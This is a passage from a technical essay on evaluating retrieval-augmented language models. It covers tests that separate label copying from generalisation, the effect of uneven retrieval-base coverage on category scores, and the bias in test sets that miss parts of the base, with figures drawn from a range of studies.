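Measuring each gain from the closed-book score allows for the covered fields being easier or more familiar. But the 14.5-point difference measures the effect of coverage only if, with equal coverage, retrieval would have added the same number of points in both groups. That may be false, since a group with a high closed-book score has less room to improve. Irrelevant examples may also have lowered accuracy in space law, which would increase the difference without any benefit to the covered fields.

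The difference also depends on which uncovered fields are chosen. With maritime law alone, it would be 19.5 − 25 = −5.5 points, so a figure based on 20 uncovered questions is very uncertain.

### Four ways to alter the base

The evaluator can remove a category's examples, change their labels, retrieve only examples with the right label or only those with the wrong one, or exclude examples that are too similar to the question. The table shows what to expect from a system that mostly reproduces retrieved examples and from one that mostly generalises.

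| Change | Mostly reproduces | Mostly generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a category's examples | Accuracy falls to the closed-book score, or below it if the model copies irrelevant labels | Accuracy changes little |
| Relabel the examples | Answers move to the new labels | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Retrieve only examples with the right label, or only with wrong ones | Accuracy approaches 100% or 0% | Accuracy changes much less |
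| Exclude near neighbours and items from the same source | Accuracy falls | Accuracy changes little |

The second row needs a qualification, because a model may reasonably treat new labels as new instructions.

### Removing a category's examples

Suppose the evaluator deletes the 220 contract examples and asks the 80 contract questions again. The search program still attaches the same number of examples to each question, but now they come from other fields. The system answered 68 of these questions correctly with the full base and 48 in the closed-book run.

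If the score falls to 48, the whole gain depended on the contract examples. The model may have copied their labels, or it may have learned from them how courts treat late delivery and applied this to different facts. Either way, the result suggests that retrieval will add little in a field the base doesn't cover.

If the score falls only to 64, 16 of the 20 additional correct answers did not need contract examples. Examples from other fields may have shown the model how to approach such questions. But some employment cases may be close variants of contract questions, since employment disputes often turn on a contract. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning the direct copying baseline on the reduced base. If copying still gets 60 questions right, the base still holds close matches. If it gets about 20, no better than guessing among four answers, copying the nearest label can't explain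 the remaining gain.

Deleting the contract examples also shrinks the base from 500 items to 280. As a control, the evaluator can delete 220 of the 280 examples from the other fields instead. If the contract score then stays at 68, the size of the base was not the cause.

Examples can improve a model's score even when they have little to do with the question. Mishra and colleagues also gave their models randomly chosen examples. On reports of political violence, Mistral 7B scored 54.8 without examples, 63.5 with random ones and 77.4 with the nearest ones, so random examples produced more than a third of the gain. On party platforms, random examples produced none of the gain.

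Any example can show a model which answers are allowed. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on nine classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 54.5% without examples and 72.9% with five random ones. Without examples but with instructions that listed the allowed labels, it was 73.6%. The closed-book prompt should therefore list the allowed answers. Otherwise, part of the gain from retrieval will come from showing the model what those answers are.

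### Tests that leave out a category

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) had models label posts from Twitter and texts planted in search results as illicit or benign. The illicit texts fell into 12 categories, such as drugs, gambling and weapons, which were removed from the demonstrations one at a time. For more than half of the categories, the removal lowered performance by less than 6%.

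The researchers conclude that models recognise new categories by features that illicit promotions share. This is plausible, but all 12 categories have the same label, "illicit". Even with the drug examples removed, a model that receives an advertisement for drugs can copy the correct label from an advertisement for gambling. A direct copying baseline without the drug examples would show how much of the performance copying could explain. Giving each category its own label would make the test stricter, but then the model could not learn the missing label from the demonstrations.

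Developers of AI agents face a similar question about memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that an agent searches before it starts a new one. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on six sets of programming tasks. For each set, the agent could search only memories from other sets.

With GPT-5-mini, the agent solved an average of 52.3% of tasks without memory and 56.0% with memories written as general advice, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The gain was 7.8 points on ReplicationBench, which involves scientific code, and zero on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. It was largest on MLGym-Bench, at 8.3 points, but all scores there are multiples of one twelfth, so the agent probably solved just one more task.

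Memories stored as raw commands and their results helped less, averaging 53.4%, and lowered the score on two of the six sets. In one case, the agent applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ project. The researchers also had GPT-5 examine the tasks that the agent solved only with the general advice. Most of these gains came from working habits, such as inspecting the code first and testing each change, and 5.5% came from specific algorithms.

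This is fairly good evidence of generalisation, although different sets may contain similar problems. It does not show how much memories from the set under test would have added. Kim and colleagues compared their agent with ReasoningBank, a method that uses such memories. On three sets, ReasoningBank averaged 60.1% and their agent 63.0%. But ReasoningBank had 97 memories and their agent had 431, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the memories' source from that of their number. A cleaner test would run one agent with and without memories from the set under test.

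Memory can transfer less well between subjects. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) built memories from a set of mathematics problems and tested Qwen3-8B with them on other material. The memories gave small and inconsistent gains on a harder mathematics competition, and accuracy on physics questions stayed below the score without memory. Memory may transfer better between coding tasks because they share programming languages and tools, so advice about running and checking code applies to many of them.

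Some tests leave a category out of the data used to train the search, rather than out of the retrieval base. *UpliftMem* (2026) describes a program that scores memories by how much they should help. The researchers trained this scorer on four of five task types, evaluated it on the fifth, and left the store of memories unchanged. This tests whether the search can handle a new type of task, but the model that answers may still receive memories of that type.

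### Relabelling the same examples

Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow the labels of retrieved examples by swapping two labels in each of their three sets of political texts: welfare and environmentalism in party platforms, protest and rally in news reports of protests, and assassination and terrorism in reports of political violence. The retrieved texts and their order stayed the same. They could also swap the two definitions in the codebook, so that definitions and examples either agreed or conflicted.

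The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the test data. The first two columns of scores use the original labels as the correct answers, and the last two use the new labels.

| Texts | Model | Nothing swapped | Only example labels swapped | Only definitions swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | Mistral 7B | 55.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| Party platforms | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 56.3 |
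| Protests | Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 51.5 | 22.1 | 56.7 |
| Protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9 | 56.6 | 27.9 | 59.7 |
| Political violence | Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 45.5 | 37.0 | 73.9 |
| Political violence | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.6 | 43.0 | 39.2 | 79.3 |

Swapping only the example labels lowered every score, even though the codebook still gave the correct definitions. Scores fell most for political violence, by 32 and 38 points. They fell less for party platforms, partly because only about 18% of those texts belonged to the two swapped categories, compared with about half of the violence reports and 87% of the protest reports.

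The last two columns differ only in how the examples are labelled. When the definitions had changed but the labels had not, the models scored poorly against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions raised the scores by 11 to 40 points, in some cases almost to the original level.

Outdated examples can be worse than none. With swapped definitions and no examples, Llama scored 56.2 on political violence. Adding examples with the old labels lowered the score to 39.2. An organisation that revises its definitions but keeps its old labelled examples could see the same effect.

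The researchers also took the texts to which a model had originally given one of the two labels and measured how often it changed to the other after the swap. With only the examples in the prompt, Mistral changed 45% of these answers on party platforms, 64% on protests and 70% on political violence. Llama changed 71%, 69% and 89%. The answers that changed therefore depended on the labels in the prompt.

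Adding the codebook with its original definitions reduced Llama's rates to 9% on party platforms and 20% on protests, but only to 79% on political violence. Political violence had more retrieved examples, and they agreed with one another most often, which may have made them harder to override.

Label names also influence the models. In another experiment without examples, Mishra and colleagues attached every definition to a different label. On the protest reports, Mistral still gave the original label 55.8% of the time and followed the new definition 10.8% of the time. When the definitions were swapped and the examples were not, replacing the label names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's score on the same reports from 22.1 to 48.0, but on political violence only from 37.0 to 40.0. A model that ignores swapped labels may therefore be relying on what it learned about familiar words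 in training, which is not evidence of generalisation.

### Shuffled labels, invented labels and the copy rate

A relabelling test can remove the influence of familiar names by using meaningless ones. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, did this with models that process both images and text. The models saw labelled pictures and had to classify a new picture into one of four classes, so guessing gives 25%. Rostami used three versions of the labels:

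- standard labels, which are the true class names
- shuffled labels, which are the same names assigned to the wrong pictures
- remapped labels, in which an invented word such as "blorp" consistently replaces each class name

If accuracy is the same with shuffled and standard labels, the model is not using the link between pictures and labels. If accuracy with remapped labels is above 25%, the model must be using the demonstrations, because it can't have learned the invented words in training.

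Rostami also measured the copy rate, the share of answers that repeat the label of the last demonstration. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, classified 94% of one set of photographs correctly without demonstrations. With one correctly labelled demonstration, its accuracy fell to 43% and its copy rate was 83%. A perfect classifier would have a copy rate of about 25% here, because the last demonstration has the same class as the photograph being classified about a quarter of the time.

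Rostami attributes almost all of the lost accuracy to this copying. That fits the result with one demonstration but not the results with more, where the copy rate fell to between 35% and 42% and accuracy ranged from 44% to 61%. When accuracy was 44%, the model got 56% of answers wrong but copied at most 42%, so at least a quarter of the errors had another cause.

The copy rate is harder to interpret in a system with retrieval, because the nearest retrieved example often has the right label, whereas Rostami's demonstrations were random. In the invented legal test, that label is correct for 64 of the 80 contract questions, so a system that answered every question correctly would have a copy rate of 80%. Copying produces a wrong answer on the other 16, so the evaluator should check how often the model gives the same wrong answers to those questions in the closed-book run.

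Most of the 11 open models in Rostami's study stayed near 25% with remapped labels. SmolVLM-2B, for instance, classified simple shapes perfectly with standard labels, with or without demonstrations, but scored only 32% with remapped ones, so it had not learned from the demonstrations.

Two models with 7 billion parameters did learn the invented words. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the photographs rose from 32% without demonstrations to 80% with 16. Four commercial models reached between 50% and 89% with eight demonstrations. With standard labels, the accuracy of one of these four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 88% without demonstrations to 12% with four. A model can therefore learn new labels from its prompt and still do badly when given correct examples with familiar names.

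A model that succeeds with remapped labels is using its demonstrations, but it could be finding the demonstration that looks most like the new picture and repeating its invented label rather than applying a rule. To tell the two apart, the test must use questions whose correct answers appear in no demonstration, as in the test of invented word endings by Yang and colleagues.

### Retrieving only right or only wrong labels

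A model that only copies labels from the retrieved examples will always be right if every example has the correct label and always wrong if none does. Long and colleagues tested both conditions with four models that are now old. For each question, they retrieved the five nearest examples from the correct class or the five nearest from all the other classes.

The table gives approximate average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the reported scores without examples and the reported changes. Llama 2 was tested on seven of the nine tasks because its safety training interfered with the two hate speech tasks.

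| Model | No examples | Nearest examples | Nearest, right class | Random, wrong classes | Nearest, wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (chat version) | 54 | 76 | 72 | 46 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 (instruct version) | 59 | 76 | 69 | 70 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 | 79 | 83 | 57 | 51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57 | 75 | 84 | 48 | 42 |
| Copying alone | – | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four models came close to purely copying the examples' labels. The chat version of GPT-3.5 answered only about 72% of questions correctly when all five examples had the right label, and the instruct version answered about 63% correctly when none did.

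Yet the labels clearly influenced the answers. Every model did worse with the nearest wrong-class examples than with random wrong-class examples. The right label was missing in both cases, so the difference must come from how closely the examples resembled the question. The effect was especially large on the news articles of AG News, where accuracy was 19 to 35 points lower with the nearest examples, depending on the model.

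Copying explains only part of the loss with wrong-class examples. In a task with two labels, all five examples then have the same label, so the model may not know what the other one is called. The chat and instruct versions of GPT-3.5 also did worse with right-class examples, which also share one label, than with ordinary retrieval. Long and colleagues found that examples with only one label made models less likely to answer in the permitted form. Listing the allowed labels in the prompt would reduce this problem.

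*Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) describes a similar test of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on questions sorted into six types. Each test question came with four demonstrations, none of which had the correct label. The model still reached considerable accuracy, so it was not simply copying from the prompt. But it had seen all six labels in training, and its answers may have come from that training.

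### Excluding near neighbours and items from the same source

Removing a whole category may remove more than necessary, so the evaluator can instead exclude only the examples most like the question. A single duplicate can be enough to reveal the answer. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues placed one copy of the test item, with its correct label, at a random position among unrelated demonstrations. Three of four models maintained near-perfect accuracy even with 128 demonstrations in the prompt.

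Besides excluding exact duplicates, Mishra and colleagues tried excluding every example whose cosine similarity to the question was 0.85 or higher. Scores changed by at most 0.8 points. This suggests that the models did not depend on near-identical texts, but the change would also be small if few questions had an example that similar, so evaluators should report how many questions lost one. The change may also be small because the next-nearest examples have the same labels as the excluded ones, which would let a model copy just as successfully.

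Excluding examples from the same source made a much larger difference. When the researchers excluded all examples from the same party platform as the test sentence, Mistral's score fell from 55.1 to 48.3 and Llama's from 57.0 to 52.4. Without any examples, Mistral scored 40.4 and Llama 48.5. About half of the gain from retrieval on party platforms therefore depended on sentences from the same document.

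Sentences in one platform often discuss the same policy, and the same person may have labelled many of them. A system that can retrieve labelled sentences from the platform it is being tested on will score higher than it would on a new platform that nobody has labelled. A legal evaluator could run the same check on court judgments.

Some evaluations keep close variants in the store on purpose. *PlugMem* (2026) tests an agent's memory with website tasks written from templates. For each template, the agent first attempts one version, may store what it learns, and is then tested on the other versions. Success shows that the agent can reuse experience, which is the purpose of memory, but it does not count as generalisation here because the store may hold a close variant of every test task.

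### Is following new labels the same as copying?

A good learner should also follow relabelled examples. If the labels "rally" and "protest" are swapped throughout a set of examples, a careful person would probably adopt the new meanings and apply them to new cases. A model that does the same may have understood the examples, so the fact that its answers change with the labels does not by itself show that it merely copied.

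Some results support this objection. Wu and colleagues reversed the labels "illicit" and "benign" in Mistral's demonstrations. With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the model did worse with reversed labels than with the original ones, but with 32 or more it did about equally well with either. A learner that weighs new evidence against what it already knows would show this pattern. But a larger set is also more likely to include a demonstration that resembles the question, which would help a model that copies.

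*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) offers better evidence that models can infer rules. The researchers gave two Qwen models the same unseen test questions with demonstrations that either fit several rules or pointed clearly to one. The models were more accurate with the clearer demonstrations, and the advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations. Clearer demonstrations would not obviously help a model that only repeated labels, unless they were also more similar to the questions.

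Other models follow labels that seem to carry no information. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) labelled demonstrations with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Models with up to 8 billion parameters then gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability. When all the demonstrations had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The paper argues that a rational learner would ignore varied nonsense. That is debatable, because a learner that has seen only those five words as answers could reasonably expect the next answer to be one of them.

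Failing to follow new labels is not a sign of better reasoning either. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares correct demonstrations with ones that swap the meanings of labels such as positive and negative, and concludes that small models cannot use the swapped meanings. Such a model seems tied to the meanings it learned in training, so it would also fail to adopt a legitimate new definition.

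An evaluator can get clearer evidence by changing only one label. Suppose the search program retrieves ten contract cases on late delivery in which the buyer's claim succeeds. If the evaluator reverses the label of the nearest case, a good learner should treat it as a probable mistake and keep its answer, while a model that copies the nearest label will change its answer. A model that copies the majority label will also keep its answer, so the evaluator also needs questions for which the majority label is wrong. Mishra and colleagues did not test single wrong labels and note that their results do not show how models would respond to them.

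A system that learns the rule behind ten late-delivery cases could handle an eleventh with unusual facts better than a system that only copies their labels, which could not handle it. If the retrieval base holds nothing relevant, neither system gets help from examples. Relabelling the examples can show that a system depends on their labels, but the evaluator has to remove the relevant examples to find out how well the system does without them.

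## Uneven coverage of the retrieval base

Many real retrieval bases have, from the start, plenty of material on some subjects and almost none on others. An evaluator who deletes a category's examples creates the same imbalance. With such uneven coverage, a system can score much higher in one category than in another even though its model is equally capable in both.

### How coverage alone creates a gap

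Coverage is the share of a category's test questions for which the retrieval base holds useful material. Let *c* be the coverage of a category, *r* the chance that the search program finds useful material when the base holds it, *u* the model's accuracy with that material in its prompt, and *b* its accuracy without it. The model gets useful material for a share *c*·*r* of the questions and has to manage without it on the rest, so

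accuracy = *c*·*r*·*u* + (1 − *c*·*r*)·*b*.

Suppose that *r* = 0.8, *u* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5 in two categories, and that only their coverage differs:

- coverage of 0.9: 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 78.8%
- coverage of 0.2: 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 56.4%

The gap is 22.4 points, although the model, the search program and the difficulty of the questions are the same. Anyone who saw only the category table could easily conclude that the model is weak in the second subject.

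The formula is equivalent to *b* + *c*·*r*·(*u* − *b*). If the closed-book accuracy equals *b*, the second term is the retrieval gain, which is 28.8 points in the first category and 6.4 in the second. Subtracting the closed-book score therefore accounts for prior knowledge but not for coverage.

Low coverage is not the only possible cause of a score of about 56%:

| Problem | *c* | *r* | *u* | Accuracy |
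|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base lacks material | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 56.4% |
| The search misses it | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 56.5% |
| The model uses it badly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 56.5% |

Only the last row describes a weakness of the answering model. A developer would fix the problems in the other rows by adding documents or improving the search.

The value of *b* may also be lower than the closed-book accuracy, because the search program attaches its best matches even when they are useless. Suppose useless passages lower accuracy from 50% to 40%. The category with coverage of 0.2 then scores 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.4 = 48%, less than the 50% it would score without retrieval. With these numbers, retrieval helps only if *c*·*r* is above (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.2, which requires coverage above 0.25.

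The example also assumes that covered and uncovered questions are equally hard. If they are not, part of the measured difference between *u* and *b* comes from difficulty.

### One model with twelve retrieval bases

The effect of coverage is clearest when the model and questions stay fixed and only the retrieval base changes. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, using CompactDS, a store of 380 billion words from twelve sources. After removing paragraphs that closely matched test questions, they gave Llama 3.1 8B three retrieved passages per question, first from each source alone and then from all twelve together.

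The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the sources. "Others" covers MMLU subjects outside science, the humanities and social science, such as medicine and business. MATH contains competition problems. The average also includes AGI Eval, a set of school and professional entrance exams, and GPQA, a set of graduate science questions.

| Retrieval base | MMLU science and maths | MMLU humanities | MMLU Others | MMLU-Pro | MATH | Average of five tests |
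|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 72.0 | 68.9 | 39.8 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics text | 63.5 | 73.1 | 70.6 | 44.1 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Educational text | 62.2 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 47.4 | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| Filtered web pages | 62.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Academic papers (peS2o) | 59.4 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| PubMed | 60.4 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 40.7 | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| All twelve sources | 64.6 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

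Retrieving from mathematics text raised the MATH score from 46.9 to 52.7, while retrieving from educational text slightly lowered it. On Others, educational text raised the score from 68.9 to 75.2, and mathematics text raised it only to 70.6. The same model therefore scored 17.9 points higher on Others than on MATH with mathematics text, and 29.3 points higher with educational text.

A retrieval base can also nominally match a subject but help little with its questions. PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature, barely changed the average and added only 1.2 points on Others. Medical exam questions may depend more on textbook knowledge than on the results of individual studies.

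Adding material on other subjects can make the search worse. The model scored 50.3 on MATH with all twelve sources, compared with 52.7 with mathematics text alone. The combined base included all the mathematics text, so coverage had not fallen, but passages from other sources probably took some of the three places for retrieved passages in the prompt. Removing the peS2o papers from the combined base raised the average from 52.2 to 53.0.

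Lyu and colleagues also removed each of the other sources in turn. The MATH score fell by 2.6 points without the mathematics text, and the Others score fell by only 1.7 points without the educational text, although that text had added 6.3 points on its own. The filtered web pages presumably contain much of the same information, since retrieving from them alone gives a score of 74.3. Removing one source can therefore make a category look less dependent on retrieval than it is.

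### Measuring coverage

Evaluators often estimate coverage by counting items, which is easy but unreliable. In CompactDS, PubMed supplies 60.4 million passages and raised the average score by 0.1 points, while mathematics text supplies 33.7 million and raised it by 3.3 points. Counts also depend on how items are labelled, so a count of maritime cases misses any case labelled as contract law that settles a maritime question.

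The distance from each question to its nearest stored item does not depend on labels, but a nearby item may be useless. Lyu and colleagues describe a MATH problem about the probability that Michael rolls at least two 1s with three dice. A passage retrieved for it was also about Michael rolling dice, but it dealt with the sum of two dice.

If the evaluator measures distance with the same embedding model that runs the search, any weakness in that model affects both. Useful examples that the search can't find will then seem to be missing from the base. Distance also doesn't measure how well a model uses the examples it retrieves. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) develops a theory of retrieval from a base whose examples differ systematically from the questions. It treats prediction itself as a nearest-neighbour process and doesn't model how a language model processes its prompt.

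For factual questions, a program can check whether the correct answer occurs in the base. The check works best when the answer is a distinctive name. It fails for answers such as "7" or "the claim succeeds", which occur in almost any suitable base, and it misses answers that are worded differently in the base.

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) controlled for chance matches. They checked whether the Wikipedia article on each drug named a disease that a medical database links to that drug. Depending on the type of link, 6.7% to 19.3% of articles did. For unrelated diseases, the figure was 0.9% to 1.4%, so few of the matches were accidental. This control does not rule out articles that name the right disease for the wrong reason, for instance as a side effect rather than as the condition the drug treats.

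People or language models can also read the material and judge whether it is useful. They can recognise a paraphrase, but their judgements also have problems. In NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, some documents count as relevant to the search "Arkansas" because the research took place there. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage, Not Averages* that these documents never mention Arkansas, so a search based on their text could not be expected to find them.

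*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 research questions to be answered with yes, no or maybe. For every question, a language model had judged that the PubMed abstracts retrieved by each of four search methods contained enough information to answer it. With abstracts retrieved by BM25, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 41% without retrieval to 66%, while Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 38% to 35%.

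Qwen may have failed to use good evidence, or the judge may have been too generous. Llama's own results suggest that the judgement was at least too coarse. Llama scored 54% with abstracts from another search method, MedCPT, even though the judge had accepted those abstracts as sufficient too.

### Pages that name only a broader family

So far, the formula has treated each question as either covered or uncovered, but a retrieval base may contain only part of an answer. One question in *CLADE* is which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a retrieved page may say only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia, the broader family.

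Rayeed and colleagues classified text from Wikipedia and PubMed by whether it named the disease in each of 3,444 facts about drugs. The text named the exact disease for 22.5% of the facts, only a broader family of diseases for 13.3%, and neither for 64.2%. Coverage also varied by type of fact, from 29.0% for facts about what a drug treats to 15.9% for facts about conditions in which a drug should not be used.

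The researchers then tested models on multiple-choice questions with five diseases and an option to say that the information was insufficient. The wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one. Granite 3.1 8B gave these results:

| The page names | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | 72.6% | 7.5% | 19.8% |
| Only its family | 30.2% | 26.5% | 43.3% |
| Neither | 15.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% |

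From these figures, we can roughly estimate how large a gap real differences in coverage could produce. If Granite were equally accurate on both types of fact within each kind of page, it would answer about 35% of the questions about treatments correctly and 25% of those about conditions to avoid. Some of this 10-point gap could still come from differences in difficulty, since facts in reference works may be better known.

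To control for question difficulty, Rayeed and colleagues compared each question's result with the closed-book result for the same question, and averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pages that named neither the disease nor its family raised the share of declined questions by 28.5 percentage points. Pages that named only the family raised it by 14.7 points, and about half of the additional answers were wrong. The effect varied between models and was close to zero for Qwen2.5 7B.

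The researchers also edited the pages for 130 questions without changing the fact. One version replaced the disease's name with the name of its family, and another deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The share of questions the models declined was 17.4 points lower with the family name than with the sentences deleted. The share they answered wrongly was 5.1 points higher, so the share they answered correctly must have been about 12 points higher.

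Rayeed and colleagues present the family name mainly as a cause of bad guesses, but on these edited pages it added more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Whether that gain is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does, and in medicine the harm is high. Partial coverage can raise both accuracy and the number of wrong answers in a category, so a table that shows only accuracy omits the increase in wrong answers.

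### Why the same base helps some models more

Coverage affects a model's score only to the extent that useful material improves on what the model could do without it, which is the difference *u* − *b* in the formula. In *RAG in the Wild*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with one large base drawn from ten sources. Every model used the same base and search program, so differences in coverage can't explain why some models gained more than others.

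| Model | Social sciences, closed-book | Social sciences, with retrieval | Humanities, closed-book | Humanities, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6% | 85.1% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 79.6% |

Retrieval widened the gap between the two subject groups from 10.0 points to 16.6 for the smallest model but hardly changed it for GPT-4o. Uneven coverage therefore seems to matter less for strong models on exam subjects they already know. All of these models are fairly old, and current ones probably know even more of this material.

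Even strong models depend on the retrieval base's coverage for obscure facts. On SimpleQA, which tests such facts, retrieving from the full base raised GPT-4o's score by 35% relative to its closed-book score. Retrieving from PubMed alone lowered it by 25%, presumably because irrelevant biomedical passages interfered with the model's answers.

Xu and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly only when it retrieved from one particular source. For Llama 3.1 8B, that source was Wikipedia on 23.8% of SimpleQA questions, even though the researchers had removed questions written from Wikipedia pages. They note that most established retrieval tests come from Wikipedia or similar text, so a base that includes Wikipedia covers those tests unusually well.

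On MMLU, the same count is harder to trust. GitHub, a source of computer code, was the only source that led to a correct answer for 1.9% of questions, compared with 1.3% for Wikipedia, although code is unlikely to hold more answers to exam questions than an encyclopaedia. A model that answers the same multiple-choice question ten times with different passages will sometimes be right only once by luck.

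The results of the biomedical study also depend on how well the retrieval base matches the test. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five models on ten sets of medical questions with four retrieval bases. They scored free-text answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the response in the same order. With PubMed as the base, Llama 3.1 8B's average over seven sets rose from 13.06 to 14.24. About 70% of that increase came from one set, BioASQ, where the score rose from 21.65 to 27.43. Experts wrote the BioASQ questions from PubMed literature, and the test included only 80 of these questions.

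On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often did harm. Mistral 7B's average accuracy fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the base.

The researchers suggest that models' weak use of evidence is the main obstacle, but acknowledge that they did not measure it directly. Low coverage could explain much of the same pattern. Several of the other sets contain patients' everyday questions, which research abstracts may not address. ROUGE-L also gives little credit to a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

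Their experiment with the 100 questions is better evidence, because the judge had already accepted the retrieved material. After the researchers added 20 unrelated documents, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy with BM25 fell from 66% to 26%, below its 41% without retrieval. All five models scored between 23% and 35%, and guessing among three answers would give about 33%. The unrelated documents may have distracted the models, but some models may also have stopped giving usable answers when the prompt became so long.

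### Selecting passages with the correct answer

A poor score with retrieval may mean that the base lacks useful material or that the search failed to rank it highly. Lyu and colleagues tried to estimate how much better the ranking could be with an "oracle", a selection method that uses the correct answer. For each question *q* with answer *a*, they retrieved 100 passages and gave each passage *p* the score

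*P*(*a* | *p*, *q*) − *P*(*a* | *q*),

which is the change in the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer when it also sees the passage. They then put the three passages with the highest scores in the prompt.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0% across MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval without retrieval, 63.0% with the best results from ordinary retrieval and 71.2% with the oracle. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B averaged 70.1% without retrieval. The researchers conclude that CompactDS could be far more useful with better search or a model that could pick out the useful passages itself.

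The result is inflated because the oracle selects any passage that pushes the model towards the right option, whether or not the passage contains evidence. Suppose that none of the 100 passages is relevant, but each has an independent 5% chance of tipping an undecided model towards the correct answer. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The oracle will find that passage because it uses the correct answer to make its selection. It will also avoid passages that mislead the model, which no real search program can do as reliably.

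Some of the improvement is probably real. Lyu and colleagues found that, for a question about when a hash table is a poor choice, passages that answered it directly were among the most effective. They also applied the oracle to Google results, where it raised the MMLU-Pro score from 42.8% to only 48.2%, compared with 63.1% for CompactDS. If the improvement came only from passages that happened to push the model towards the right answer, the two results should be closer. However, the Google passages came from at most ten pages per question, so they may have been too alike to push the model towards different answers.

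An evaluator could measure how much of the oracle's gain is artificial by running the same selection with a wrong option as the target. If the chosen passages move the model to the wrong answer almost as often as the original selection moves it to the right one, much of the gain comes from the selection itself. Even without this control, the oracle gives a useful ceiling on accuracy. The model still missed 37% of MMLU-Pro questions with the oracle, probably because, for many of them, none of the 100 passages contained anything it could use.

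### Parts of the base that no question reaches

The opposite problem occurs when the retrieval base covers a subject that the test does not. If 60 of the invented contract examples concern insurance but no test question does, the contract score does not measure how well the model handles insurance.

Klearman and colleagues looked for such regions in NFCorpus, which pairs about 3,600 medical documents with 323 test questions. A language model listed the main entities in each document, such as diseases and foods, and a clustering program grouped related entities into 326 clusters. They then assigned the documents and questions to these clusters. Together, 26 of the clusters contained 17.3% of the collection but received only 1.1% of the questions. One of them, on immune cells and their functions, had 122 documents and one question.

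They also show how such gaps distort an average. Let *wₖ* be the share of real questions that belong to region *k*, *ŵₖ* its share of the test questions, and *μₖ* the system's performance there. The expected error in the overall score is

bias = Σ(*ŵₖ* − *wₖ*)*μₖ*.

Suppose a system scores 70% on questions about one region and 30% on questions about another, and users ask about both equally often. Its true average is 50%. If 90% of the test questions are about the first region, the test score will be about 66%. Adding more questions in the same proportions reduces the random error in the score but not the 16-point overestimate.

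In NFCorpus the error is probably in this direction, because search quality was lower in the neglected clusters where the researchers could measure it. Weighting also affected which of two embedding models scored higher. Across 1,000 resampled versions of the test, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small beat a Cohere model in 32.2% of cases when every question had equal weight, and in 63.3% when every cluster had equal weight.

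Equal weights are not necessarily better. A region may have no test questions because nobody asks about it, and the number of documents on a subject is a poor guide to how often people ask about it. Klearman and colleagues accept that the real shares are usually unknown and recommend reporting results for each region.

To fill the gaps, a language model wrote questions from the documents. In a test of similar size, the share of clusters with at least one question rose from 50.9% to 90.3%, and the share of documents in clusters with five or more questions from 11% to 53%.

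Such questions can test the search but can't measure coverage, because each one starts from a document in the base, which makes *c* in the formula close to 1 by construction. They may also differ from what people ask. *The Coverage Illusion* reports that when the Danish National Encyclopedia's search system was tested with artificial questions, over 90% of searches appeared to need help from a language model to retrieve enough relevant material. Under the system's actual rules, only 27.8% of real users' searches did. An evaluator should measure coverage with real questions wherever possible, and use generated ones to explore regions that the real ones miss.

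### Thinning, splitting and separate scores

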